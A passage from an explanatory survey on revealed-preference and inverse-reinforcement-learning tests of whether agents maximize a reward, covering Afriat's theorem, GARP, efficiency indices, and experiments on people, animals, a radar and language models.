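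Some environments help little with either purpose. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited data from one environment can leave a strictly larger set of possible rewards than data from another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition doesn't protect against this when data are finite. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the agent has a 75 percent chance of moving to state 0 whatever it does. In the second, the chance is 25 percent, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly.

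If that action raises the probability to 26 percent, the rank condition holds. But the action matters so little that the agent would take it 49.8 percent of the time in state 0. An agent with the opposite reward, which wants to be in state 0, would take it 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need roughly 50,000 choices to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an observer who settled on the opposite reward could do very badly with it in a third environment. They propose replacing the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how far apart two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of rewards that each leaves undetermined.

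### What the observer has to assume

All these tests assume that the agent knows how its environment has changed. Suppose an agent likes only the left room and has learned the first wiring, so it presses red on the left and green on the right. Someone then swaps the wires without the agent knowing, and it keeps pressing the same buttons. An observer who compares the two policies would conclude that no non-trivial state-only reward explains them, although the agent still likes only the left room and is only mistaken about the buttons.

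The obvious remedy is to wait until the agent has had time to learn and its behavior has stopped changing. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one could observe a single agent that adapts as its environment changes, as investors do, instead of several agents in different environments. The observer would then have to leave out the period of adjustment, when the agent may also be trying actions just to see what they do.

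States and actions must also mean the same thing in both environments, because how we name the actions can determine whether a Markov reward explains the same button presses. In the button example, the observer could name the actions "red" and "green", or "stay" and "leave". With "red" and "green", the transitions change between environments but the policy stays the same, and a state-action reward explains it. With "stay" and "leave", the two environments are identical, but the agent stays on the left and leaves the right under the first wiring and does the opposite under the second. Since it makes different choices in the same state, no Markov reward can make all of its choices strictly best.

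The right names depend on what the agent distinguishes, which the observer may not know. Abel and colleagues leave open the similar problem that Alice may not know how Bob represents the state. An experimenter could get some evidence by repainting the buttons without rewiring them. An agent that cares only about where it ends up should ignore the new colors once it has learned what the buttons do.

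For agents that choose at random, the weight λ on the entropy bonus must stay the same too. Villin and colleagues assume that they know it. If λ could differ between the two wirings, the logarithms of the two products would have to be equal only after each was multiplied by its own λ. Products of 4 under the first wiring and 16 under the second would then be acceptable if the agent weighted the bonus half as much under the second. Products of 4 and 1 would still fail, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and no positive weight can change that.

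Finally, the reward has to stay the same across environments. Adding the wiring to the state would give each environment its own reward, so comparing behavior across them could not rule anything out. Sometimes separate rewards are the correct description. For example, moving the walls of a maze may change how exposed a mouse feels on a given square, and therefore how much being there is worth to it.

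## How do these tests compare with Afriat's theorem?

Economists test shoppers much as an experimenter tests an agent in several environments. They observe purchases as prices change and check whether a single utility function, which scores each basket of goods by how much the shopper likes it, can explain them all. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which one can. This condition is easier to meet than the one for Markov rewards, because utility can be almost any function of the basket, while total reward has to be a weighted sum of visits.

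### What the theorem says

On day t the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys a bundle xₜ. Both are lists with one entry per good, and pₜ·xₜ is the total cost. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, start from the familiar problem that a constant utility makes every purchase optimal. The usual solution is to assume that more is better.

Under this assumption, a purchase can reveal a weak or a strict preference. If the shopper buys A when B costs the same or less, A is at least as good as B. If B costs less, A must be strictly better, since the shopper could have bought B and spent the change on a little more of everything. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict one.

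Sydney Afriat published the theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian restated it in terms of GARP in 1982. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, these statements are equivalent:

- Some utility function under which more is better explains every purchase.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all days s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

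The conditions in the third statement are Afriat's inequalities. We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on day t, and λₜ as what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper that day. A linear program can find these numbers or show that there are none.

A utility maximizer satisfies GARP. The converse is harder to prove, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives a short proof for the case where no two bundles cost the same on any day. If the purchases satisfy GARP, then on at least one day the shopper bought the cheapest bundle on the list. Otherwise we could go from each day's bundle to one that was cheaper that day, and since the list is finite, we would eventually complete a cycle, which GARP rules out. We set aside a day when the shopper bought the cheapest bundle, and find a utility and a λ for each remaining day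 in the same way. Then we give the set-aside day's bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the other days' inequalities, and make that day's λ high enough to satisfy its own.

These numbers give a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all days t.

For any bundle the shopper could afford on day t, that day's term is at most uₜ, so U is at most uₜ too. Afriat's inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) is exactly uₜ, so no affordable bundle was better than xₜ.

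This U is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions. So if any utility function under which more is better explains the purchases, a concave one does too, and assuming diminishing returns rules out no further behavior. For example, someone might like tea and like coffee but dislike having half of each. They would never buy the mixture on a straight budget line, so their purchases can't show how much they dislike it. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that concavity can add restrictions if there are infinitely many purchases or if prices aren't linear, such as when the price per unit rises with the quantity.

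In the theory of optimal growth, by contrast, concavity prevents a patient planner from cycling through three stocks of capital. This is because the planner's discount factor fixes how much next period's capital is worth now, whereas λₜ in Afriat's theorem can take any positive value on each day.

### A shopper who violates GARP

A shopper buys 1 apple and 2 pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys 2 apples and 1 pear.

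| Prices of apples and pears | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | **5** (bought) | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 4 | **5** (bought) |

Each time, the other bundle would have been a dollar cheaper, so each bundle must be strictly better than the other. Afriat's inequalities have no solution here, because they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, but λ₁ and λ₂ must both be positive.

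The argument assumes that the shopper could have spent the spare dollar. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which goods come only in whole units. A shopper with $3 buys one unit of the first good at prices of 3 and 2, and one unit of the second at prices of 2 and 3. This violates GARP, but a shopper who cares only about the number of units could make both choices, because $3 buys at most one unit on either day. The violation shows only that the shopper wasted a dollar that had no other use. Our shopper could have used the spare dollar. On the first day, $5 would have bought 3 apples and 1 pear, which is better than 2 apples and 1 pear if more apples are better.

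### How serious is the violation?

In 1973, Afriat proposed a measure now known as the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, suppose we infer that a shopper prefers A to B only if B would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent on A. The index is the highest e for which the purchases satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no highest.

In the example, the bundle the shopper turned down cost 80 percent of what they spent. If e is above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and GARP fails. If e is 0.8, each preference becomes weak, and GARP allows a cycle of weak preferences. The index is therefore 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the index as a measure of waste. Whatever well-behaved utility function the shopper has, on at least one day they could have been just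 as well off spending about 20 percent less.

Other measures give different results for the same purchases. Varian's index allows a separate e for each purchase and averages them. It is 0.9 here because relaxing one of the two comparisons is enough to satisfy GARP. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together, which here is one half. According to the monograph on revealed preferences, both are NP-hard to compute, whereas Afriat's index only requires checking GARP at a series of values of e.

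*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. Suppose a shopper buys 2 apples and 1 pear on a day when each fruit costs $1, then 1 apple and 2 pears on a day when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. On the first day both bundles cost $3. On the second day the chosen bundle cost $5 and the other cost $4. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the preference revealed on the first day and breaks the cycle, so the index is still 1.

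### Could a random shopper pass?

Passing a test means little if almost anyone would pass it. A test's power is the probability that it rejects behavior that doesn't fit the hypothesis, and a common benchmark for measuring power is a shopper who chooses at random.

Kitamura and Stoye (2018) explain in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* that, with two budgets, choices are inconsistent only if each bundle lies below the other budget line. In our example, one third of each line lies below the other. A shopper who picks a random point on each line therefore violates GARP with probability 1/9, so the test has about 11 percent power. If we had raised the shopper's income without changing the prices, the lines would never cross and the power would be zero.

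More goods can make the problem worse. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that if budget shares are uniformly random and the number of purchases is fixed, the probability of passing approaches 1 as the number of goods grows. Suppose there are ten goods, five at $1 and five at $2, and the two groups swap prices on the second day. A random shopper violates GARP only about 2 percent of the time. A basket that includes many goods costs roughly 25 percent more at the other day's prices, because half the prices double and half are halved. The shopper usually can't afford one day's basket on the other day, so the purchases reveal no preference between the two baskets.

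We can calculate power in the same way for an agent. In the two rooms with red and green buttons, suppose an agent tosses a coin in each room to pick a button for that room. Under one wiring, two of the four policies fit only trivial state-only rewards. If we swap the wires and the agent tosses coins again, 14 of the 16 pairs of policies fit only trivial state-only rewards. Adding the second environment raises the power from 50 to 87.5 percent. For state-action rewards in a single environment, the power against deterministic policies is zero, because every deterministic policy is strictly optimal for some reward.

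### From baskets to visits

An agent in an MDP also chooses from a limited set. Its environment determines which occupancy measures it can produce, and it selects one of them by choosing a policy.

| Shopper | Agent |
|---|---|
| Prices and income | Environment |
| Bundles the shopper can afford | Occupancy measures the agent can produce |
| Bundle bought | Occupancy measure of the observed policy |
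| Utility | Total discounted reward |
| More is better | The reward is non-trivial |

The last row is the loosest match. A shopper can leave money unspent, but an agent's discounted visits always have the same total. Assuming that more is better therefore rules out constant utilities but not trivial rewards, which we have to exclude separately.

The fixed total also means that no alternative is ever cheaper, so the agent's choices reveal only weak preferences unless we assume that the options it passed over are worse. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a result for this case, which Richter published in 1966 and which applies to choices from any kind of set. A preference ordering can make the chosen options exactly the best ones if and only if the choices contain no cycle with an option that was available and not chosen. We can apply this result to occupancy measures from different environments,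 but an ordering of occupancy measures doesn't have to come from a reward.

### Why consistent choices can still fail

Total reward is linear in visits. For shoppers, this would mean that each apple adds the same utility however many apples they already have.

Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples and 1 pear on a day when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and buys 1 apple and 3 pears the next day, when the prices are reversed. Each day the chosen bundle costs $5 and the other would have cost $7, so the choices satisfy GARP. But if each fruit had a fixed utility, the shopper would buy both kinds only if they were equally good value for money. A pear would have to be worth two apples on the first day and half an apple on the second.

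The same thing can happen in an MDP. Suppose an animal finds either food or water at each step, and these are the two states. In the orchard it finds food 80 percent of the time, at the lake 20 percent of the time, and in the valley half the time. In one environment it chooses between the orchard and the valley at each step, and in another between the lake and the valley. It always chooses the valley in both. If the first state is equally likely to be food or water, and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected discounted visits are as follows.

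| Policy | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Always orchard | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Always valley | 5 | 5 |
| Always lake | 2.3 | 7.7 |

The animal's choices contain no cycle, since it prefers the valley to each alternative. The product of the two counts would explain these choices, since it is 25 for the valley and 17.7 for either alternative. But no non-trivial state-only reward explains them. If the valley is at least as good as the orchard, water must be at least as rewarding as food. If it is also at least as good as the lake, food must be at least as rewarding as water, so the two must be equally rewarding.

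Matching totals prove this too, as they did for rankings that no reward fits. Here, two valley policies have the same total visits as one orchard policy and one lake policy. A cycle is a special case. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the chosen and rejected options are the same three, so their totals match. For a linear reward, totals can match even when the chosen and rejected options differ.

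A reward for going to the valley would explain the animal's choices, and so might a state-only reward if the state included hunger and thirst.

Economists have also studied conditions stricter than GARP. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the shopper every day, we can set every λₜ to 1. Adding Afriat's inequalities around any cycle of purchases then gives

p₁·(x₂ − x₁) + p₂·(x₃ − x₂) + … + pₙ·(x₁ − xₙ) ≥ 0.

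This condition is called cyclical monotonicity. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) shows that a shopper's choices satisfy it exactly when they fit a quasilinear utility, which is the utility of the basket plus the money left over. *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) relates GARP to a weaker condition, cyclical quasi-monotonicity.

Polisson and Quah give an example of purchases that satisfy GARP but not the stricter condition. A shopper buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each, perhaps for a holiday, when both cost $2. The shopper could have afforded the smaller bundle on the second day but not the larger one on the first, so there is no cycle of preferences. But the stricter condition fails because the shopper bought more when prices were higher, which makes the sum 2 − 4 = −2.

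GARP can also miss mistakes that are obvious once we know what the goods are. Dziewulski and colleagues consider assets that pay out in only one of two equally likely states. For instance, suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs $2, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs $1. Someone spends $2 on one rain ticket. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so this satisfies GARP. But two dry tickets would have cost the same and paid twice as much with the same probability. To detect this mistake, we have to assume that people prefer better odds or larger payouts, much as we assume a particular form of reward when testing an agent.

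### An efficiency index for policies

We can construct a counterpart of Afriat's index for MDPs. The following is only a construction for comparison, not an established measure. For each non-trivial reward, find the values of the best and worst policies from the start state, and measure how far the observed policy is from the worst toward the best:

(V_π − V_worst) / (V_best − V_worst).

The index is the highest such fraction that any reward of the allowed form can give. If we scale rewards so that the best and worst policies differ by 1 in value, 1 minus the index is the smallest loss we have to allow. Without this scaling, we could make the loss as small as we liked by shrinking the reward. If there are several environments, we use each reward's lowest fraction across them.

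The agent that always goes clockwise from room 1 has an index of 0.70 for state-only rewards. The best explanation is the reward for room 2, under which the agent earns 3.32, compared with 4.74 for the best policy and 0 for the worst. We can confirm that no other state-only reward does better if we solve a linear program for each possible pair of best and worst policies. "Always anticlockwise" also scores 0.70, by symmetry, and the other six policies score 1.

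An agent that tosses a fair coin in every room scores 0.66, so a score of 0.70 is only slightly better than random choice. Afriat's index needs a similar benchmark, because with our two budgets it can't fall below 0.5, even for a shopper who spends everything on the more expensive fruit each time.

The policy index also has a weakness that Afriat's does not. Suppose we add to the ring a pit that the agent could enter but never does. A reward of −1 for the pit and 0 for every room then makes the agent's behavior optimal, and the index rises to 1. Giving a shopper one more bad option wouldn't change Afriat's index, which depends only on prices and the bundles the shopper bought. We could avoid the problem by requiring the reward to matter among the rooms the agent visits, but then we would have to decide how much it should matter.

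### Testing a radar for a goal

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) uses Afriat's theorem to test whether an enemy radar, rather than a shopper, is maximizing some utility function. The radar tracks a target. When the target changes how it maneuvers, the radar can respond by changing its signal or dividing its time differently.

In one version, the radar divides its time among several targets. The expected precision of the radar's estimate of a target's position serves as that target's price, and the share of time the radar spends on the target serves as the quantity. The budget limits the radar's average precision, so the radar can spend more time on a target whose position is less certain. The targets change the prices by maneuvering and can observe how the radar reallocates its time.

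Measurement errors could make a consistent radar appear to violate GARP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore find the smallest correction that would make Afriat's inequalities solvable, and calculate how often measurement errors alone could require a correction that large. If that is rare enough, they reject the hypothesis that the radar maximizes utility. This limits the rate of false rejections to a level chosen in advance. They also try to increase the test's power by adjusting the maneuvers so that a radar without a utility function is less likely to pass.

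The result depends on having the right budget, since a radar that maximizes utility under some other limit could fail the test. The later monograph also describes how a radar could make its true utility harder to identify by giving up a little performance so that its responses only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities for that utility.

The monograph presents revealed preference as a generalization of Ng and Russell's method, because it tests for a utility function before estimating one, lets the observer probe the system, and handles continuous responses. But Afriat's theorem doesn't require the utility to be a sum of rewards over time. A radar could pass the test because some utility function fits each response separately, even if no Markov reward explained how the radar planned from one moment to the next.

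### Gathering evidence and searching

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) comes closer to sequential decisions. Its agent gathers evidence that the analyst doesn't see, then stops and makes a final choice. Gathering evidence costs the same in every environment, but the costs of the final choice vary. The analyst knows the true state and the agent's final choice.

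The agent has to meet two conditions. No other final choice should have had a lower expected cost, given what the agent's choice reveals about its evidence. And swapping its ways of gathering evidence among the environments shouldn't reduce its total costs. The second condition constrains a sum around a cycle, much like cyclical monotonicity. According to the monograph, constant utilities and free information satisfy both conditions trivially, so the analyst has to require the inequalities to hold by some margin.

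An agent can pass without being optimal, because the analyst compares its strategy in each environment only with the strategies it used in the others. For example, an agent that gathered evidence equally badly everywhere could pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that an analyst can't run a stronger test with such data.

The monograph includes a special case that is very close to a test on occupancy measures. An agent searches several locations for a hidden target, and the cost of searching each location varies between environments. The analyst knows how many times, on average, the agent searches each location in each environment. The expected cost is the sum of these counts, weighted by the search costs. The agent passes if, for each environment, there is some list of costs under which its counts from that environment have an expected cost no higher than its counts from any other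 environment.

Suppose an agent searches two locations an average of 3 and 4 times in one environment, but 2 and 3 times in another. The second strategy searches both locations less, so no positive search costs can explain why the agent didn't use it in the first environment. If the averages were 3 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 4 in the second, the agent would pass the test, because searching the second location could have a high cost in the first environment and a low cost in the second. The test allows costs to differ between environments, so it is more lenient than one that requires a single reward for all of them.

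### When tastes change

Afriat's theorem assumes a shopper's utility function stays the same. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) lets it change from one period to the next. One person's purchases over time can then never refute the model, just as an agent's behavior across environments rules nothing out if each environment can have its own reward.

Data on many people can still refute it, if we assume that the distribution of tastes doesn't depend on the budgets people face. Take the two budgets for apples and pears, and suppose that on each day 60 percent of shoppers buy a bundle that costs less at the other day's prices. If everyone's tastes stayed the same, at least 20 percent would have to prefer each of two bundles to the other. Kitamura and Stoye show how to extend this reasoning to many budgets. Their test is easier to apply because it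 compares only the shares of the population that choose in each way, so it doesn't require following the same people. But shoppers who chose at random would pass it here, since each day only a third of them would buy such a bundle.

Kashaev and colleagues follow the same people over time, so they can also test how choices in different periods are related. They applied their method to an online experiment in which 2,135 people chose between pairs of lotteries. Eight percent made choices that no fixed utility function could explain, but the model with changing tastes fitted the population. That model no longer fitted when everyone was required to maximize expected utility. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, much as total reward is linear in visits, so this is another case where choices fit a general utility but not a linear one.

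The model is dynamic only in that tastes can change. In each period, people choose whatever they currently like best, and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. To test whether people plan ahead, we would need to record how their choices change their later options, as in an MDP.

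## What have tests on people, animals and AI systems found?

Most people and animals choose fairly consistently when one choice doesn't affect the next, but few people plan a series of choices optimally. Language models have scored higher than people on some tests of consistency, though their results depend on the prompt. The experiments test three hypotheses: that some utility function explains a set of purchases, that people allow for their own later choices when they plan, and that people maximize a reward chosen by the experimenter, usually money.

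### Dividing a budget

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between points in two accounts at given prices. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The experimenters picked one of the choices at random and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account.

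The experiment tests whether people's choices satisfy GARP, the hypothesis in Afriat's theorem. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so on average the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 percent to remove a person's violations of GARP. In an earlier, similar experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people averaged 5.1 percentage points below younger people, and people with low incomes averaged 3.3 points below people with high incomes.

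Someone could get a perfect score in this experiment by always putting everything into the first account. A utility equal to the number of points in that account explains this behavior but makes little sense when both accounts are equally likely to pay and the first is often the more expensive one. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Suppose someone buys 4 points in account A and 1 in account B when A costs 2 per point and B costs 1. The mirror image is buying 1 point in A and 4 in B when A costs 1 and B costs 2. Each bundle costs 9 when the person buys it, and the other would have cost only 6, so the two choices violate GARP. With the mirror images included, the average index fell to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that people care only about how much they might win and how likely they are to win it, not which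 account pays.

Households also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Adjusting for income from earlier years as well barely changed the estimate. The researchers conclude that the index measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters outside the experiment. But people with high scores might differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

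*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) points out that scores might not carry over between settings, because the same person can have different preferences, budgets and decision rules in each one. Using only two accounts also limits the test. With two goods, any longer cycle of preferences contains a direct conflict between two purchases, so checking for longer cycles adds nothing. It can matter when there are three or more goods.

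### Pigeons, rats and monkeys

Experimenters can set an animal's wage by choosing how much work it has to do for each serving of food. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a test on four pigeons that chose between food and leisure. Once each bird's behavior had settled, the experimenters halved its wage and gave it half its usual food for free, so it could still do the same work as before for the same total amount of food.

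For example, suppose a bird made 4,000 responses for 100 servings before the change. After the change, it gets 50 servings for free and earns more at half the old rate. If it made 6,000 responses, it would now get 125 servings, but the same work would have earned 150 at the old rate. It would be choosing something worse than an option it had already turned down. If it made 2,000 responses, it would get 75 servings instead of the 50 it would have earned at the old rate, so this option is new. A bird with consistent preferences may therefore work less than before, but not more.

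All four birds worked less. This result alone is modest evidence, because all four would have worked less one time in 16 if each bird had been equally likely to work more or less. Kagel and Battalio report that further tests at other wages also agreed with the theory, except at the highest wage. There, the researchers could not tell whether the birds' behavior had become unstable or their preferences had changed. Each data point in that range took three months or more to collect.

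In an experiment with rats, one rat could choose between root beer and Tom Collins mix. The experimenters changed the relative price of the drinks and then restored it, but the rat's consumption of root beer did not fully return to its old level (p < 0.01). GARP allows two different choices from the same budget if the rat was indifferent between them. It seems more likely that the rat formed a habit during the price change, in which case an observer would have to include the habit in the state.

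Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found a more serious failure when the goods were essential. When they sharply changed the relative prices of food and water, but left the rats able to afford what they had been consuming, the hungry and thirsty rats left part of their budget unspent and lost a lot of weight. No utility function in which more is better can explain this. Kagel and Battalio admit that nothing in economic theory would have led them to expect it.

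For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos taught six capuchin monkeys to trade metal tokens for food. Each monkey received a budget of tokens at the start of a session and spent them one at a time, choosing between two experimenters who offered different foods. When the researchers changed the prices or the size of the budget, the monkeys adjusted their purchases in ways that satisfied GARP.

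The same monkeys did less well with gambles. Suppose two experimenters each hand over one piece of food half the time and two pieces the other half. One always shows the monkey one piece beforehand, so a second piece looks like a bonus. The other always shows two pieces, so getting only one looks like a loss. The monkeys strongly preferred gambles with bonuses to gambles with losses, even when they received the same amount of food from both.

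A reward that depends only on the food received makes these two gambles equally good, so it can't explain a strict preference between them. A Markov reward could explain it if the state also included the amount on display. The experiment used six monkeys from one social group, so it can show that a capuchin can behave this way, but it gives only a rough idea of how common the behavior is.

### Do people plan backward?

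In these experiments, buying one thing today doesn't change what is for sale tomorrow. Planning requires more, because a planner has to work out its later choices before making the first one.

*A Test of the Principle of Optimality* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) tested whether people do this. The 20 subjects moved through a branching tree on a computer screen. They chose left or right three times, and a random draw sent them left or right after each choice, so there were 64 possible end points. Subjects received the amount at the end point they reached, which was between £0 and £50.

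Choices alone reveal little in a decision tree, since any path can be explained by some set of values for the end points. Even if we assume that only money matters, we don't know how each person feels about risk. Carbone and Hey avoided this problem by recording how people reached their decisions. Subjects could see a payoff only by opening that end point on the screen. They had no pencil or paper, but could type notes at any point in the tree, and the software recorded every keystroke. Someone planning backward would first note the better option, and its worth, at each of the 16 possible last choices. They would then use those notes to do the same for the four possible middle choices, and finally for the first choice. This procedure is the same whatever their attitude to risk.

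None of the 20 subjects followed it. Many worked backward from the end points but ignored the choices they would make along the way. One subject compared the average of all 32 payoffs on the left with the average of all 32 on the right, although their own later choices would rule out three quarters of them. This is the same as assuming they would make every later choice by tossing a coin. Carbone and Hey think this might describe all or part of the behavior of more than half their subjects.

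For one of the study's four sets of payoffs, we can calculate how much this mistake costs someone who cares only about the average payoff. The table gives the amounts in pounds.

| First move | Average of all 32 payoffs | Average payoff with the best later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 18.66 | 21.13 |
| Right | 19.31 | 20.88 |

Someone who averages everything, forgetting about their own later choices, goes right, while someone who plans properly goes left. The mistake costs the first person 25 pence on average if they choose well from then on. A proper planner who was cautious about risk, with utility equal to the square root of the money, would also go right. An observer who saw only this move could not tell the cautious planner from the person who averages everything.

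The notes make the experiment informative, but people may have done some of their planning in their heads. They also played only once, on an unfamiliar task. Finally, the experiment tests how people decide, whereas the hypothesis that someone maximizes a reward concerns only what they do, and a person can choose well using a crude method.

### Three ways to play a game

In *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, Houser, Keane and McCabe (2002) studied choices instead, and set money as the reward in advance. Their 139 subjects chose between two options in each of 15 rounds. Option 2 paid more on average at first. Option 1 paid a large bonus to anyone who had already chosen it six to nine times, but switching back to it from option 2 cost 5,000 points, or 50 cents. Payoffs also varied randomly, and subjects saw both payoffs before choosing.

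The best strategy is to choose option 2 only if it pays more than option 1 by at least a threshold that depends on the round and on earlier choices. In the first round, the threshold is 3,733 points. If a player still hasn't chosen option 1 by the fifth round, it rises to about 6,000, because time is running out to earn the bonus.

One subject had unusually good offers for option 2 and took them in rounds 2 to 5. In round 6, the threshold was 5,921 points and option 2 was worth 6,021 more than option 1, so taking it again was just worthwhile, and the subject did. In round 7, the threshold jumped to 10,070, and the subject switched to option 1 just in time to collect the bonus in the last four rounds. An optimal player would have made the same choices.

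Only 11 people made the optimal choice in every round. Houser and colleagues identified three decision rules among the others, using a statistical model that estimates how many rules a group uses and what those rules are, while allowing for random errors.

| Type | Share of people | Average earnings lost | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational | Over a third | 2.3% | Never delays the bonus to make it last |
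| Fatalist | About 40% | 11.7% | Gives up on the bonus after a slow start |
| Confused | About a quarter | 18.6% | Cares less and less about the bonus |

A player who ignored the future altogether would lose about 25 percent. All three groups did better than that, and all three used roughly the right threshold in the first round. But in later rounds, fatalists who had rarely chosen option 1 early on lowered their threshold when they should have raised it.

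Nobody in the experiment, even in the near-rational group, ever took option 2 to save the bonus for a better offer. This was a systematic mistake. The bonus lasts until the player has chosen option 1 four more times, so a player with rounds to spare should sometimes save it.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the mistakes, since people played 66 practice games on average and the confused group practiced most. But the labels are less certain for individuals than for the group. In tests on simulated players, the method gave the near-rational ones, on average, a 70 percent probability of being near-rational.

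The results show that not everyone in the group maximized expected money exactly. Each person could still have maximized some reward, since an extra reward for option 2 could explain why the fatalists gave up on the bonus. The size of the losses is more informative because it shows how well money alone explains each group's behavior.

### Choices that people don't expect to face

A policy also specifies what the agent would do in states it normally never reaches, and an observer rarely sees those choices. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, collected such choices by making the task so simple that nobody should get it wrong. Participants chose one of two boxes and then took one of the two amounts of money in it. The best plan is to choose the box with the largest amount and then take it.

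When participants had just one box, they took the smaller amount 2.37 percent of the time. When they had to choose a box first, they chose the wrong one 5.73 percent of the time. Those who had chosen the wrong box were then over 10 percentage points more likely to take the smaller amount in it. The main reason is that people who make more mistakes are more likely to end up in a state that a careful person avoids.

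When an observer combines data from many people, the choices in rarely visited states come disproportionately from careless people, so they are a poor guide to what a careful person would do there.

The researchers asked a separate group to predict these choices. The group expected too many mistakes overall, but learned too little from the mistakes they were told about. Their predictions used only about one ninth of the information in a wrong first move. More than one in eight of the group always gave a wrong first move zero probability, and when asked to imagine that one had happened, they still expected no more mistakes than usual afterwards. The action value Q* involves the same assumption that one mistake doesn't predict more, since it is defined for an agent that acts optimally after any action, however bad.

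The experiment tests whether people choose optimally for a fixed reward, more money, and by that standard most did very well. But choosing the box with the smaller maximum can be right for someone who expects to make mistakes later. Suppose one box holds £0.45 and £1.65 and another holds £1.35 and £1.45. The first has the larger maximum, but the second is the better choice for anyone who expects to take the smaller amount more than 18 percent of the time. Few people make mistakes that often, so this can explain only a small part of the results.

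### Language models as shoppers

Researchers have given budget tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In an early test, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, the timing of payments, sharing with others, and food. According to *Revealed Rationality*, GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments.

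GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the test was fairly easy, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A model could also score high without weighing alternatives. If it always spent half its budget on each good, it would score exactly 1, because that rule maximizes a standard utility function, the product of the two quantities.

Later studies found more inconsistency in models' choices. *Revealed Rationality* reports that models satisfied GARP much less often when Wen (2025) gave them roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, but far fewer when models reasoned longer before answering. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly behave as if they maximize expected utility, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) still found a good deal of inconsistency when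 they varied the questions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It recommends using the tests to diagnose problems in a particular system rather than as evidence that language models have stable utility functions.

Whether sensitivity to wording counts as a contradiction depends on whether the wording is part of the state. Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee when a question mentions tea first, and coffee to tea when it mentions coffee first. The model contradicts itself if the state includes only the two drinks, but if every wording counts as a new state, no change of wording can reveal a contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* recommends writing each problem in mathematical form, then describing it in several ways and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation.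 Changing the role the model plays is different, because an economist and a biotechnologist may reasonably want different things, so the role should stay the same throughout a test.

Training methods could also affect the results. Developers often start by fitting a reward to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every answer a score, and the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in their scores. It therefore assumes more than GARP does. Some newer methods drop this assumption and allow preferences to form cycles. In March 2026, the *Survey* reported that nobody had run GARP tests on models trained with these methods.

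These tests all measure static choice, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can plan or that a single Markov reward explains its behavior across environments.

### Training models to be consistent

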